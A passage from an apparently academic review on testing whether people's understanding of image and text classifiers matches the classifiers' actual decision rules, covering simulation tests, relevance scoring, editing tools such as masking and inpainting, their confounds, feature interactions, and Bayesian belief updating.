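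In Arora and colleagues' study of hotel reviews, seeing the simple classifier's word weights helped people flip its answer mostly while the weights were on the screen. During practice, people who saw the weights flipped the answer on 36.7% of reviews, compared with 8.2% for people who didn't. In the test, when nobody saw the weights, the figures were 16.0% and 15.0%.

If the editing tool used for exploration still works during the test, users can change a test picture slightly and copy the classifier's answer. The tool has to be switched off, and the test pictures have to be new.

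When people get no help during the test, their results depend partly on memory. Hase and Bansal's students had trouble remembering what they had learned. Colin and colleagues let people look back at the practice pictures during the test, and Arora and colleagues put one test review after every two practice reviews.

Hiding the names of the classes can create another leak. Researchers sometimes call the classes "Class 1" and "Class 2" so that users can't rely on what they already know about them. When Poché and colleagues did this, the best-scoring explanations only revealed which class each label stood for. The language models taking the test could no longer see these explanations, but they had learned what the labels meant and could classify the texts themselves. Poché and colleagues recommend that every study of this kind include an explanation that reveals only the class names, to see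 how well it scores.

### Relevance judgements

The most direct way to learn which features people think a classifier uses is to ask them. Sixt and colleagues asked participants whether legs, colour, shape, posture and background were each "relevant" or "irrelevant" to the Two4Two classifier. Participants wrote a sentence to justify each answer and earned a bonus of £0.40 for every correct answer.

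Sixt and colleagues scored people by the percentage of correct answers. As three of the five attributes counted as relevant, someone who called everything relevant would get 60%. It is better to separate hits from false alarms, as *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) does for explanations in recommender systems. The hit rate is the share of relevant features that the user calls relevant. The false-alarm rate is the share of irrelevant features that the user calls relevant. Subtracting the second from the first gives 1 for a perfect set of answers and 0 for a user who gives the same answer to every question. Four imaginary users would score as follows:

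| Called relevant | Correct answers | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 60% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 40% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Legs, colour | 80% | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Legs, colour, shape, background | 80% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last two users have the same percentage of correct answers, though one missed a relevant feature and the other thought an irrelevant one mattered.

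Sixt and colleagues' results look different when scored this way. One group of participants saw 50 pictures sorted by the classifier's certainty, and another saw pictures in which one animal gradually turned into the other. The second group recognised more of the relevant attributes, with an average hit rate of 91% against 79%. But its false-alarm rate was also higher, at 25% against 17%, so the gap between hit rate and false-alarm rate was similar in both groups (66 and 62 percentage points). Much of the second group's apparent advantage came from a greater readiness to call attributes relevant. A third group saw highlighted regions meant to show the classifier's "concepts". Its hit rate was 37% and its false-alarm rate 75%, which is much worse than guessing.

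Signal detection theory has a standard way to separate the ability to tell features apart from the readiness to say "relevant". With *H* for the hit rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate, the formulas, as given in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), are

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½ (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)).

Here *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. A higher *d*′ means better discrimination, and a negative *c* means that people say "relevant" readily. For the sorted pictures, *d*′ is about 1.8 and *c* about 0.1. For the gradually changing ones, *d*′ is about 2.0 and *c* about −0.3. These formulas suit groups better than individuals, because *z* is infinite for rates of 0 and 1, which are common when each person judges only five features. Even then, the difference between the rates can be calculated for every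 person.

A correct relevance judgement can still rest on a wrong belief. For example, someone may rightly say that colour matters but think that red counts towards Peeky, when it counts towards Stretchy. The written justifications also show that people gave the same answer for different reasons. Among those who saw the gradually changing pictures, 29 thought the background was irrelevant because they saw no change in it. Another 9 correctly noticed a slight change but considered it too subtle to matter.

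The list itself may also influence people. A user who had never thought about the background may start to suspect it when a question mentions it.

### Describing the rule

Researchers can avoid suggesting features by asking users to describe the classifier's rule in their own words. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer and colleagues compared such descriptions with forward simulation for 200 people. They used time series, drawn as line charts, because people can rely on what they see when shown pictures. Each line moved up and down at random, and the researchers added a peak for class A or a valley for class B somewhere along it, covering 15% of its length. They simulated the AI instead of training a model, and it always chose the class that matched the added shape.

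A heatmap over the line marked the stretch that the AI had supposedly used. Each participant saw heatmaps of only one quality. In the best group, the marked stretch lay exactly over the added peak or valley, apart from some random noise. For the other groups, the researchers moved it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it was in the right place. Participants made 20 practice predictions, learning the AI's answer after each, and then 20 test predictions without feedback. The heatmap stayed visible during the test but didn't reveal the answer, because it marked only a location, and a peak and a valley were equally likely there. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

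| Correctness of explanations | People | Mean forward accuracy | Described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Average accuracy was clearly lower with explanations that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct ones. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, as the true difference could be anywhere from zero to about 15 points. Going from 70% to 55% made little difference, probably because people were already close to guessing. Scores within the best group were split, with 23 people getting at least 80% of the test right and many others staying near 50%. Nobody scored above 75% with the 70% or 55% explanations.

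Two coders judged whether each person described the AI's rule correctly, incorrectly or not at all. In the best group, 23 people got at least 16 of 20 predictions (80%) right, but only 12 of them described the rule correctly. Nine described a wrong pattern and two gave none. Someone guessing has only about a 0.6% chance of scoring that high, so these 11 people had learned something that let them predict the AI, even though they didn't describe its rule correctly.

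Baer and colleagues offer two explanations. These participants may have learned to work with the heatmap without forming an accurate picture of the AI, or may have understood the pattern but been unable to describe it. Both probably happened. Participants who answered wrongly often named the line's trend or variability, and someone who wrote about an upward trend may have been looking at the rising side of a peak. The researchers can't separate the two explanations because they asked for only one description and didn't test participants with edited lines.

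Mismatches also occurred in the other direction. With the 85% explanations, 17 people described the rule correctly, but only 8 of them predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly. Some may have got credit too easily, since a brief mention of "peaks" could be enough. The coders initially agreed on 86.5% of the descriptions, so the scoring also involved some judgement. More than a tenth of all participants wrote only about the heatmap, for example that the AI "focused on the hot areas", which describes the display rather than the rule.

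### Self-rated understanding

Self-ratings are the easiest measure to collect, as users only rate their agreement with statements such as "I understand how the AI works". They are also the least reliable, partly because people tend to overestimate their understanding. Rong and colleagues found that explanations usually made people feel they understood more, but had mixed effects on tests of understanding. In Hase and Bansal's study, the explanations that people rated highly weren't noticeably better at helping them predict the model's output. For the film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 out of 7 was associated with a change in prediction accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

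In Baer and colleagues' experiment, self-ratings correlated with accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. The correlations in that group ranged from 0.28 to 0.43 across the five statements people rated, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In the other groups they were mostly near zero. Within the group that saw fully correct explanations, the relation appeared mainly among people who predicted at least 80% correctly (0.21 to 0.33), while the correlations for the rest were between −0.15 and 0.10. These subgroups had only 23 and 28 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. But if the pattern holds, self-ratings are least informative about the people whose beliefs most need correcting.

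Better questions may help a little. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed six statements about whether a system feels predictable, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." They tested the statements on 200 people who had to predict whether a program would label sentences positive or negative. The ratings were somewhat related to how accurately people predicted, but explanations changed the ratings without changing people's accuracy, and making the program more random reduced their accuracy without lowering the ratings.

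Approval of a model is an even worse measure of what users believe about it, because users in Sixt and colleagues' pilot studies judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

### Combining the measures

A researcher can claim that people's mental models match the decision logic only if the same people can both predict the classifier's answers and identify what those answers depend on. Group averages can't show this, since some people might improve only at predicting and others only at naming features. In Baer and colleagues' best group, 23 of 51 people (45%) reached 80% in forward simulation, but only 12 (24%) also described the rule correctly. With the 85% explanations, 8 of 51 (16%) passed both tests.

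For an image classifier, the combination of measures should include counterfactual simulation, in which users predict how the classifier would label an edited photo. A user might believe that only snow makes the husky classifier answer "wolf", when any pale ground does. That user would predict the label of most ordinary photos correctly and would also be scored as correct for saying that the background matters. A question about a photo edited to show pale sand would reveal the mistake.

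The order of the tests matters because earlier questions can influence later answers. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. Before exploration, give a forward simulation test with all four combinations of true and predicted class in equal numbers.
2. After exploration, switch off the tool and repeat the test with new pictures of similar difficulty. Half of the participants should get the two sets of pictures in the opposite order, in case one set is easier.
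3. Ask for a free description of the rule before any list of features appears.
4. Ask which features matter and in which direction, and score the answers by hits minus false alarms.
5. Show edited pictures in which one feature or a combination has changed, and ask for the classifier's new answer without giving feedback.
6. Collect self-ratings last, and report them as confidence rather than understanding.

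Steps 3 to 5 measure beliefs only after exploration. Asking the same questions beforehand would show how each person's beliefs changed, but people would also learn from the questions which features to explore. A comparison group that answers the same questions without exploring can provide a baseline instead.

Weaker results can still support narrower claims. If only forward simulation improves, people have become better at predicting the classifier's output on pictures like those in the test, which may be all some users need. If people name the right features but predict badly, they probably don't know how much each feature counts or how the features combine.

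## What editing an image can and cannot show

Between the tests before and after exploration, users edit pictures and watch the classifier's output. Some tools let them paint over a region, others remove an object and fill the gap, and others use an image generator to alter an attribute such as hair colour. CHM-Corr++, a tool for classifying birds, instead lets users choose which regions the classifier attends to, without changing the picture. The output always shows how the classifier responds to the edited picture, but it is hard to work out which aspect of the edit caused that response.

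### Painting over regions

The tool by Yun is a web page with a picture, a brush and an eraser. The classifier behind it is ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, a collection of photos sorted into 1,000 classes. A session goes like this:

1. The user looks at the picture, the classifier's top class and its confidence score.
2. The user paints over the parts that they think don't affect the answer.
3. The program masks the painted parts and runs the classifier on what is left.
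4. The user compares the new answer with the old one, then paints more or erases some of the paint.

Because users paint over what they consider irrelevant, every round tests a belief. If they are right, the answer should stay the same.

Yun tried this on five photos, but made all the edits and tested no users, so the results show how the classifier responded to the edits but not what users would learn about it.

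| Photo | Visible after first edit | Answer | Visible after second edit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden retriever | The dog | Golden retriever, 0.49 | Its face | Labrador retriever, 0.83 |
| Soccer ball | The ball | Soccer ball, 0.94 | The ball and the leg touching it | Soccer ball, 0.86 |
| Coffee mug | The mug | Coffee mug, 0.74 | The mug without its handle | Pill bottle, 0.44 |
| Bakery | The shelves | Tobacco shop, 0.08 | The shelves, a person and some of the interior | Bakery, 0.46 |
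| Cinema | The screen and stage | Spotlight, 0.14 | The screen, stage and some seats | Cinema, 0.32 |

Yun concludes that the mug, particularly its handle, strongly influences the classifier. With only the mug visible, the score for "coffee mug" rose to 0.74, so the classifier didn't need the surroundings. When Yun masked the handle too, the answer became "pill bottle" at 0.44. A mug without a handle is more or less a cylinder, so the mistake is sensible and makes Yun's conclusion more believable.

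However, Yun masked the handle only after masking everything around the mug. In the full photo, the surroundings might have been enough for "coffee mug" even without a handle. The tool also shows only the top class, so a user can't see how far the score for "coffee mug" fell. The new score could be anything up to 0.44. The dog's case is clearer. "Labrador retriever" scored 0.83, so "golden retriever" can't have scored more than 0.17.

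### Removing an object and filling the gap

Painted patches look unnatural, so *Interactive Classification for Deep Learning Interpretation* (Cabrera, Hohman and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool that uses inpainting, which fills a gap with content meant to blend in with the rest of the picture. The user marks an object, and one of two algorithms replaces it. Telea is quick enough to run in a web browser, while PatchMatch gives better results but needs a server. The classifier then runs again, and the tool lists the top five classes and their scores for the original and the edited picture.

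In a photo of boats at a dock, replacing the masts of a couple of boats with sky changes the top class from "dock" to "ocean liner". In a photo of a baseball player throwing a ball, the classifier still recognises a baseball player after the user replaces the ball, the glove and the base with brown dirt. Cabrera and colleagues also mention a picture of a water bottle whose classification changes to "concert" when the user removes a person.

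They describe the dock result as a failure, since the edited picture still shows a dock. The edit also created boats without masts, which may simply look more like liners, so a user who concludes that masts count towards "dock" could be wrong. The baseball result shows that the classifier doesn't need the ball, glove or base as long as the player is visible, but it may still use them when they are there.

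The paper reports no user study. Its two classifiers, SqueezeNet and MobileNet, were small networks chosen for speed. Their particular mistakes are now of historical interest, but newer tools still use the same approach.

### Altering attributes with an image generator

Neither painting nor filling can show whether the colour of an object matters, because both remove the whole object. Kirchler, Graf and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Requires Interactivity*, used StyleGAN2, a network that generates realistic pictures from lists of numbers called styles. Their tool works in four steps:

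1. The program searches for a style that makes the generator reproduce the user's photo.
2. The user picks reference pictures that resemble the photo except in what they want to study. To study make-up, they might pick faces of similar age and orientation with more or less of it.
3. The user swaps or blends the styles in some of the generator's layers. A large picture has up to 18 of these, so the tool lets users adjust neighbouring layers together.
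4. The program generates the new pictures and sorts them by the classifier's score.

Kirchler and colleagues used five faces to explore a classifier that labels faces as smiling or not smiling, with scores from −1 to 1. Heatmaps from four methods pointed mainly to the mouth, and partly to the eyes, as one would hope. When they edited the images, however, closing an open mouth hardly lowered the score in two of the faces, although adding a slight smile to another flipped the answer. Giving one face darker skin and hair changed an uncertain answer to a confident "not smiling". Adding some make-up to the same face changed it to a confident "smiling", without noticeably changing the expression.

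The effects varied between faces. For two faces, the classifier's answer stayed the same when the skin tone changed, and on one face make-up had the opposite effect. Kirchler and colleagues suspect the training photos are partly responsible. The photos showed celebrities, and female celebrities at public events are more likely than the average celebrity elsewhere to be both smiling and wearing make-up.

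They also warn that skin tone and lighting can't always be told apart in these pictures, because a face may look darker if it has darker skin or if there is less light on it. In the face that the classifier switched to labelling "not smiling", the eyes had also become somewhat larger, which may have influenced the result. The edits therefore show that the classifier reacts to something other than the mouth, but they are weaker evidence that skin tone is the cause. Kirchler and colleagues tested no users either, and they acknowledge that people can still misread interactive results in favour of what they already believe.

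Generated pictures are especially useful for combining features that rarely occur together. A second classifier distinguished oxeye daisies, which are white with a yellow centre, from Californian poppies, and seemed to rely mainly on colour. But when Kirchler and colleagues generated a flower with a daisy's colours and a form closer to a poppy's, the classifier labelled it a poppy with moderate confidence. A user who had only recoloured flowers could have missed the role of form.

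### Newer editors

Today's image editors follow written instructions, so users no longer need reference pictures. *Semantic Robustness Probing via Inpainting* (Steckhan, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) presents SemProbe, a tool for testing a safety system that detects hands near a saw. SemProbe tests an object detector, but the procedure would be much the same for an image classifier. The user uploads a photo, masks a region and either types an instruction or picks a factor such as gloves or sawdust from a list. The image generator FLUX.2 [klein] redraws the region, and the tool shows the detector's results and confidence scores before and after the edit.

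In Steckhan and colleagues' demonstration, the share of hands that the detector found fell by 39 percentage points with heavy sawdust, by 20 with low light, and by only 1 with motion blur. Engineers could find such results useful, but the paper reports no study of what users learn from the tool.

An editor can also change an image gradually. In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler (2026) trained three classifiers to tell cats from dogs. One learned from ordinary photos, one only from dark cats and light dogs, and one only from light cats and dark dogs. They then used an editor to darken a light-coloured dog's fur step by step. Both biased classifiers switched answers along the way. The ordinary classifier always answered "dog", though its logit for "cat" rose.

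The steps between the original and final picture can matter. Penzel and Denzler give the hypothetical example of a young person whose hair turns from brown to grey to white. A classifier might predict a higher age for grey hair and a lower one for white, since some young people have platinum blonde hair. A user who compared only brown with white could conclude that hair colour has no effect.

Written instructions rarely specify what should happen to every pixel. *PromptPack* (2026) lets users mark where a change may occur and which part of the instruction applies there. This gives them more control, though the marked region can still change in more than one way.

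### Three possible causes of a changed answer

Suppose a user paints over the handle of a mug and the classifier's label changes. The classifier may have relied on the handle, or it may have responded to the paint. The edit may also have changed something else, such as the mug's outline or a shadow on the table.

Painting over part of an image can have a surprisingly large effect on a classifier's answer. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares in ImageNet photos and gave them to ResNet-50, the network in Yun's tool. Its answers changed quickly even when they blacked out the least relevant squares first. In one example, it labelled a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black. When they blacked out half of each picture at random, its answers shifted towards a few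 classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The network was apparently classifying the pattern of black squares.

Yun's edits covered large connected areas rather than scattered squares, so they may have done less damage. Still, the missing background may not be the only reason for the golden retriever's score of 0.49.

The colour of the paint can also count as evidence for a particular class. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) found that a classifier often labelled a prairie grouse as a black grouse when parts of the photo were blacked out. A user who saw this might conclude that the hidden part distinguishes the two birds, when the black paint caused the error. Jain and colleagues tested eight paint colours with LIME, which works by hiding regions. For ResNet-50, LIME's top-ranked regions agreed across colours hardly more than randomly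 chosen regions would.

Newer networks have this problem too. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that a vision transformer, a more recent kind of network, correctly labels "tumor". When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the label changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. A doctor using a painting tool could easily draw the wrong conclusion from such a change.

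A natural-looking fill is less conspicuous than paint, but it is not neutral, as the boats without masts show. Sridhar and colleagues note that realistic fills can also introduce artefacts.

The third cause is that something else changes along with the feature. This is common because features tend to occur together. Li and colleagues' AI agent first concluded that a classifier recognised teddy bears by their educational settings. It then generated new pictures with and without such settings, and the scores didn't fit that conclusion. The highest scores came from pictures of a child interacting with the bear. Classrooms often contain children, so adding a classroom had probably added the real cause as well.

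Damage to the image can also build up as users make more edits. *V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou et al., 2025) describes a classifier that classifies scenes by whether a driver should stop or go. After an automated editor removed the car, the classifier's output was still "stop". The output changed only after several more edits had heavily altered the picture, so it would probably be wrong to credit the last edit with the change.

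### Control edits

A user can separate these causes by making a further edit that keeps one of them and leaves out the others.

| Possible cause | Control edit | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The paint or fill | Put a patch of the same size and shape somewhere else | The answer changes there too |
| The colour or content of the fill | Cover the same feature with other colours and fills | The answer depends on the fill |
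| The image generator | Regenerate the picture without changing anything in it | The answer changes anyway |
| Something that changed along with the feature | Change only that other thing | The answer changes without the feature changing |

If the classifier's answer changes whenever the feature is removed, no matter what replaces the feature, and none of the controls changes the answer, the missing feature is the most likely cause.

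The size of the change also matters. Suppose the logit for "coffee mug" is 4, falls to 1 when the user paints over the handle, and falls to 3 when they paint over an equal area of the table. The paint itself seems to account for about 1 point of the 3-point drop, and the loss of the handle for the other 2. This assumes that the paint does equal damage in both places and that the patch of table is irrelevant to the classifier. Either assumption may be wrong, so it's better to try several places for the second patch and average the results.

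For generated pictures, the most basic control is an edit that changes nothing. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) compares edited pictures with ordinary ones that the image generator has also reproduced, so both sets share any peculiarities of the generator. Edited pictures in Kirchler and colleagues' tool should likewise be compared with the generator's reproduction of the photo, not the original photo.

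A null edit doesn't reveal side effects of the instruction, so Penzel and Denzler also used their editor to darken the background behind the dog. No classifier's prediction changed, so the editor itself or a darker picture in general didn't cause the flips after the fur edit. This is a good control, but the fur edit may still have altered something else about the dog.

In the smile example, the user would have to dim the light while keeping the skin tone fixed, and enlarge the eyes while keeping everything else fixed. If neither edit changes the classifier's answer, skin tone becomes a much more convincing explanation. Kirchler and colleagues' generator couldn't reliably make these changes separately.

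A checklist can catch some failed edits. *SafetyPairs* (2025) has a language model write roughly five yes-or-no questions for each edit, about what should have changed and what should have stayed the same. A second model answers them from the edited image, and one wrong answer is enough to reject the edit. Unlike a check that only measures where pixels changed, this can catch mistakes inside the edited region, but it misses anything the questions don't cover.

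Researchers can sometimes avoid replacement effects. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches, so Jain and colleagues could leave some out instead of painting over them. The answers stayed the same or changed to something related. For other networks, Sridhar and colleagues add a small correction to the logits, fitted so that answers for masked pictures match those for complete ones. This takes little compute, but users would then be exploring the corrected classifier, so the reference importance should come from that classifier too.

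Penzel and Denzler also changed the physical scene. They photographed toy animals on a turntable from all sides and measured how well CLIP matched each photo to the animal's name. The match was best when the animal stood sideways to the camera. For small objects, this method avoids the need for a generator.

### When either feature is enough

Even a perfect edit can mislead if the user makes only one change at a time. Suppose a classifier labels a photo "coffee mug" if it detects a handle or coffee, and the user's photo shows both. The user removes the handle, and the label stays the same. They put the handle back and remove the coffee, and the label still doesn't change. They conclude that neither feature matters, although the classifier uses only those two.

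Removing either feature alone leaves the answer unchanged, but that does not make the feature irrelevant. Each edit shows only that the classifier does not depend on one feature while the other is present. To find the rule, the user has to remove both at once, which changes the answer.

Users who don't undo each edit before making the next can reach different conclusions depending on the order of their edits. If they remove the handle and then the coffee, the classifier's answer changes at the second step, and they may conclude that only the coffee matters. If they remove the coffee first, they may conclude that only the handle matters. In Yun's mug demonstration, the handle also disappeared last.

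### When both features are needed

Another classifier might answer "coffee mug" only if it detects both a handle and coffee. Removing either one from the same photo would change the answer. The user would rightly conclude that both matter, but might wrongly think that either would be enough.

In this case, if the user starts from a photo with neither feature, adding only a handle or only coffee changes nothing, so the user again concludes that neither matters. Removing features one at a time therefore hides those that can replace each other, and adding them one at a time hides those that only work together.

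Four pictures are enough to tell the rules apart. The table gives made-up logits for "coffee mug", and a positive logit means the classifier answers "coffee mug". The last column shows a third possibility, in which each feature adds 4 to the logit.

| Picture | Either is enough | Both are needed | Effects add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle and coffee | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Coffee only | 5 | −3 | 1 |
| Handle only | 5 | −3 | 1 |
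| Neither | −3 | −3 | −3 |

Someone who saw only the label couldn't distinguish the first rule from the third, since both give "coffee mug" for the first three pictures. The confidence score helps because it falls from 0.99 to 0.73 under the third rule when one feature disappears, but doesn't change under the first.

To summarise the four pictures in one number, let *h* be the fall in the logit when only the handle disappears, *c* the fall when only the coffee does, and *b* the fall when both do. Then

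joint effect = *b* − (*h* + *c*).

The drop in the logit when both features are removed, minus the sum of the drops when each is removed alone, is 8 − 0 = 8 if either feature is enough, 8 − 16 = −8 if both are needed, and 8 − 8 = 0 if their effects add up. Logits are better than confidence scores for this calculation because scores near 1 can hardly rise. Suppose the effects add up and the logits are 10 with both features, 4 with one and −2 with neither. Removing one feature would lower the confidence score only from 1.00 to 0.98. The user would probably take that for no effect, even though each feature contributed 6 points to the logit.

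### How often this happens in real classifiers

Real classifiers have interchangeable features. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided ImageNet photos into 49 squares and searched for the smallest sets of squares that kept at least 90% of the classifier's original confidence when the rest of the photo was black. In a photo of a goldfinch, any one of three different regions was enough. They describe such a classifier's logic as a list of alternatives, each of which requires all of its own squares, so it combines the two mug rules.

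The reported average of about two separate regions per photo overstates how often photos have more than one. In the paper's breakdown, 79% to 87% of photos had only one such region, depending on the search method, and 11% to 18% had two or more. When regions could overlap by one square, 13% to 31% of photos had two or more. The searches may have missed some regions, and the black squares may have lowered the classifier's confidence. The classifier was VGGNet, an old network, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

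Networks differ in how they combine evidence. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) repeated the search with 13 networks on 5,000 photos, using blur instead of black. They then removed squares from each sufficient set and counted the smaller sets that still kept at least half of the confidence. On average, ResNet-50 had about 300 of these and the transformer Swin-T had about 7,300, partly because Swin-T's sufficient sets were larger and so had more subsets. Even so, the gap suggests that Swin-T added up evidence from many parts of the picture, while ResNet-50 relied more on a few alternative combinations.

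A user exploring a network like Swin-T should therefore watch for small drops in the confidence score, because removing one part will often leave the label unchanged. With a network like ResNet-50, the score may not change until the user removes parts of several alternatives at once.

More than one edit can also change a classifier's answer. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) edits a photo of a jay until the classifier labels it a bulbul, another kind of bird. Allowing changes in only one region at a time gives two different edits that both work. A user who found one of them would have no reason to think it was the only one.

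Trying every combination of features soon becomes impractical. Six features that can each be present or absent give 64 pictures. Participants in the study by Panigrahi and colleagues could make all 64, but they mostly tried one edit at a time. A shorter plan is to remove each feature alone, then remove all of them, then put each one back alone. With the original, that makes 14 pictures for six features. This plan detects any feature that is enough by itself and any that the classifier can't do without.

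But this plan can still miss alternatives that consist of several features. Suppose a classifier labels an image "coffee mug" if it detects a handle and a rim, or coffee and a spoon. Removing any one of the four doesn't change the label, and neither does restoring any one after all four are removed. Of the plan's edits, only removing all four shows that these features matter. The user would then have to try removing pairs. Removing the handle and the coffee changes the label, but removing the handle and the rim doesn't.

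## How beliefs change over repeated rounds

A user rarely works out a classifier's rule from one edit. Even the short plan for testing six features takes 13 edits, and the user has to interpret each result in light of the earlier ones. Whether exploration leads to convergence therefore depends on how users revise their beliefs from round to round.

### What a learning curve has to show

A learning curve plots a measure of the user's beliefs, such as their accuracy in forward simulation after every five edits, against the number of rounds. Convergence requires accuracy to rise over the rounds on new pictures, because someone who has edited one husky photo twenty times may just remember the answers. Accuracy also has to stay high after the user stops using the tool.

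Researchers can test this last point by withdrawing the help. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), novices diagnosed 15 cancer cases with an AI and then 15 without it. In the unaided cases, they were slightly better calibrated than people who had practised without AI. This result is about their own diagnoses, not their beliefs about the AI, but researchers could test beliefs about a classifier in the same way, by taking away the editing tool and repeating the test a week later.

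Some studies summarise performance across all rounds as a single slope. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) tracked regret, the gap between the best possible reward and the reward a participant got. Regret fell from question to question, and the paper concludes that people were gradually refining their mental models. This conclusion is plausible, but a slope can't show whether people were still improving at the end or what they had come to believe.

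The made-up numbers below show why the shape of the curve matters. Three people explore the husky classifier, which outputs "wolf" whenever the bottom of the photo is pale. The last column shows their accuracy for photos of huskies on pale sand.

| User | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Pale sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns slowly | 50% | 55% | 60% | 65% | 65% |
| Reaches a plateau | 55% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
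| Settles on "snow means wolf" | 55% | 80% | 95% | 95% | 5% |

More rounds would distinguish the slow learner from the user who is stuck. They wouldn't reveal the third user's mistake, which shows up only on photos with pale sand. On ordinary photos, this user has the best curve.

Group averages can hide how individuals learn. If a different tenth of the group suddenly notices the snow each round and jumps from 50% to 100% accuracy, the average rises steadily by 5 points a round, although nobody is learning gradually. But individual curves are hard to interpret when tests are short. On a seven-picture test, someone whose true accuracy is 75% will score between 57% and 100% about nine times in ten.

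### Revising a belief with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule specifies how much a result should change a belief. Suppose a user is testing a classifier on a photo of a wolf in snow. They give a probability of 0.8 to "the classifier uses the animal" and 0.2 to "the classifier uses the snow". They then mask the animal, and the answer stays "wolf".

If the classifier used the animal, the user would expect this result with a probability of only 0.2. If it used the snow, they would expect it with a probability of 0.9, allowing for some chance that the mask itself upsets the classifier. The new belief in snow is its old probability times the probability of the result under that belief, divided by the sum of the same product for both beliefs:

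(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.34 ≈ 0.53.

So one edit makes snow slightly more likely than the animal. A second independent result of the same kind raises the belief in snow to about 0.84, and a third to about 0.96. Each result multiplies the odds in favour of snow by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5.

The results have to be independent, so the user needs to test different photos. If the user masks the same wolf again, an ordinary classifier will give the same answer, and the user learns nothing new. Someone who counted five repeats as five separate results would be more than 99% sure that the classifier relies on the snow, when the evidence justifies only 53%.

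Masking the animal is a good test because the two beliefs predict different results. Had the answer changed to "husky", the belief in snow would have dropped from 0.2 to about 0.03. Now suppose the user covers a small tree at the edge of the photo instead. Both beliefs predict that the answer will stay "wolf", say with a probability of 0.95. When it does, the new belief in snow is

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.2,

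which is where it started. A user could make a hundred such edits, reason perfectly about every one, and still have a flat learning curve. Researchers who see a plateau should therefore check which edits people made before concluding that they can't learn. They can calculate how much an ideal reasoner would have learned from the same edits. If the answer is "very little", the problem is the choice of tests.

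### When the true rule isn't among the possibilities

The user in this example will never arrive at the true rule, "pale ground", because it isn't one of the two beliefs they are considering. After masking the animal in five snowy photos, they will be more than 99% sure that the classifier uses snow. Bayes' rule only compares the beliefs under consideration, so the user ends up with whichever one fits the results best, even if it is wrong.

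Evidence against a belief may not weaken it if the evidence counts equally against the alternative. Suppose the user assigns the snow belief a probability of 0.84, and the classifier then labels a husky on pale sand as a wolf. This label had a probability of perhaps 0.1 under the snow belief, since there is no snow, and about 0.1 under the animal belief, since the animal is a husky. Because these probabilities are equal, the user stays at 0.84.

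The user should have taken the surprise as a sign that both explanations might be wrong. A user can allow for this by reserving some probability for "something else". Suppose they start with 0.05 for it, scale the other two explanations down to 0.76 and 0.19, and assume that "something else" gives every result a probability of 0.5. After two edits that mask the animal, the probability of "something else" is 0.06. One husky on sand raises it to 0.25, and a second, independent one raises it to 0.63. The user still doesn't know the classifier's rule, but now has a good reason to look for a new explanation.

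### Learning from 15 pictures

Colin and colleagues measured how people's predictions of image classifiers improved over three sessions. They recruited 1,150 people online for three tasks. One used a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, modelled on the original study. Another used a classifier that sorted leaves into two plant families, which they chose because leaf shape doesn't distinguish them. The third used a standard ImageNet classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

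In each session, people studied five pictures with the classifier's answers. Depending on their group, they also saw one of six kinds of heatmap, a control heatmap, or no explanation. The control heatmap marked eye-catching parts of the picture without using the classifier, in case any heatmap at all made people pay more attention. Everyone then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new pictures, shown without heatmaps.

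The analysis covers the 723 people who passed a practice task, a quiz on the instructions and some easy check questions. In the practice task, people used heatmaps to work out a rule, so the results may be too optimistic for those who have trouble reading them.

Utility-*K* is their Utility score, the ratio of accuracy with explanations to accuracy without them, after *K* training pictures. A value above 1 means that the explanations were useful. For huskies and wolves, the best method was Grad-CAM, which produces coarse heatmaps from one of the network's last layers:

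| Pictures studied | Accuracy with Grad-CAM | Accuracy without explanations | Utility-*K* | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.6% | 55.7% | 1.39 | 49% |
| 10 | 85.7% | 66.2% | 1.29 | 58% |
| 15 | 84.1% | 62.9% | 1.34 | 57% |

People with Grad-CAM were about 22 points ahead after five pictures and about 21 points ahead after fifteen, so their lead didn't grow over the sessions. Both groups improved in the second session and then levelled off. The small drops in the third session are probably noise, because each figure comes from about 30 people answering seven questions and has a margin of error of several points.

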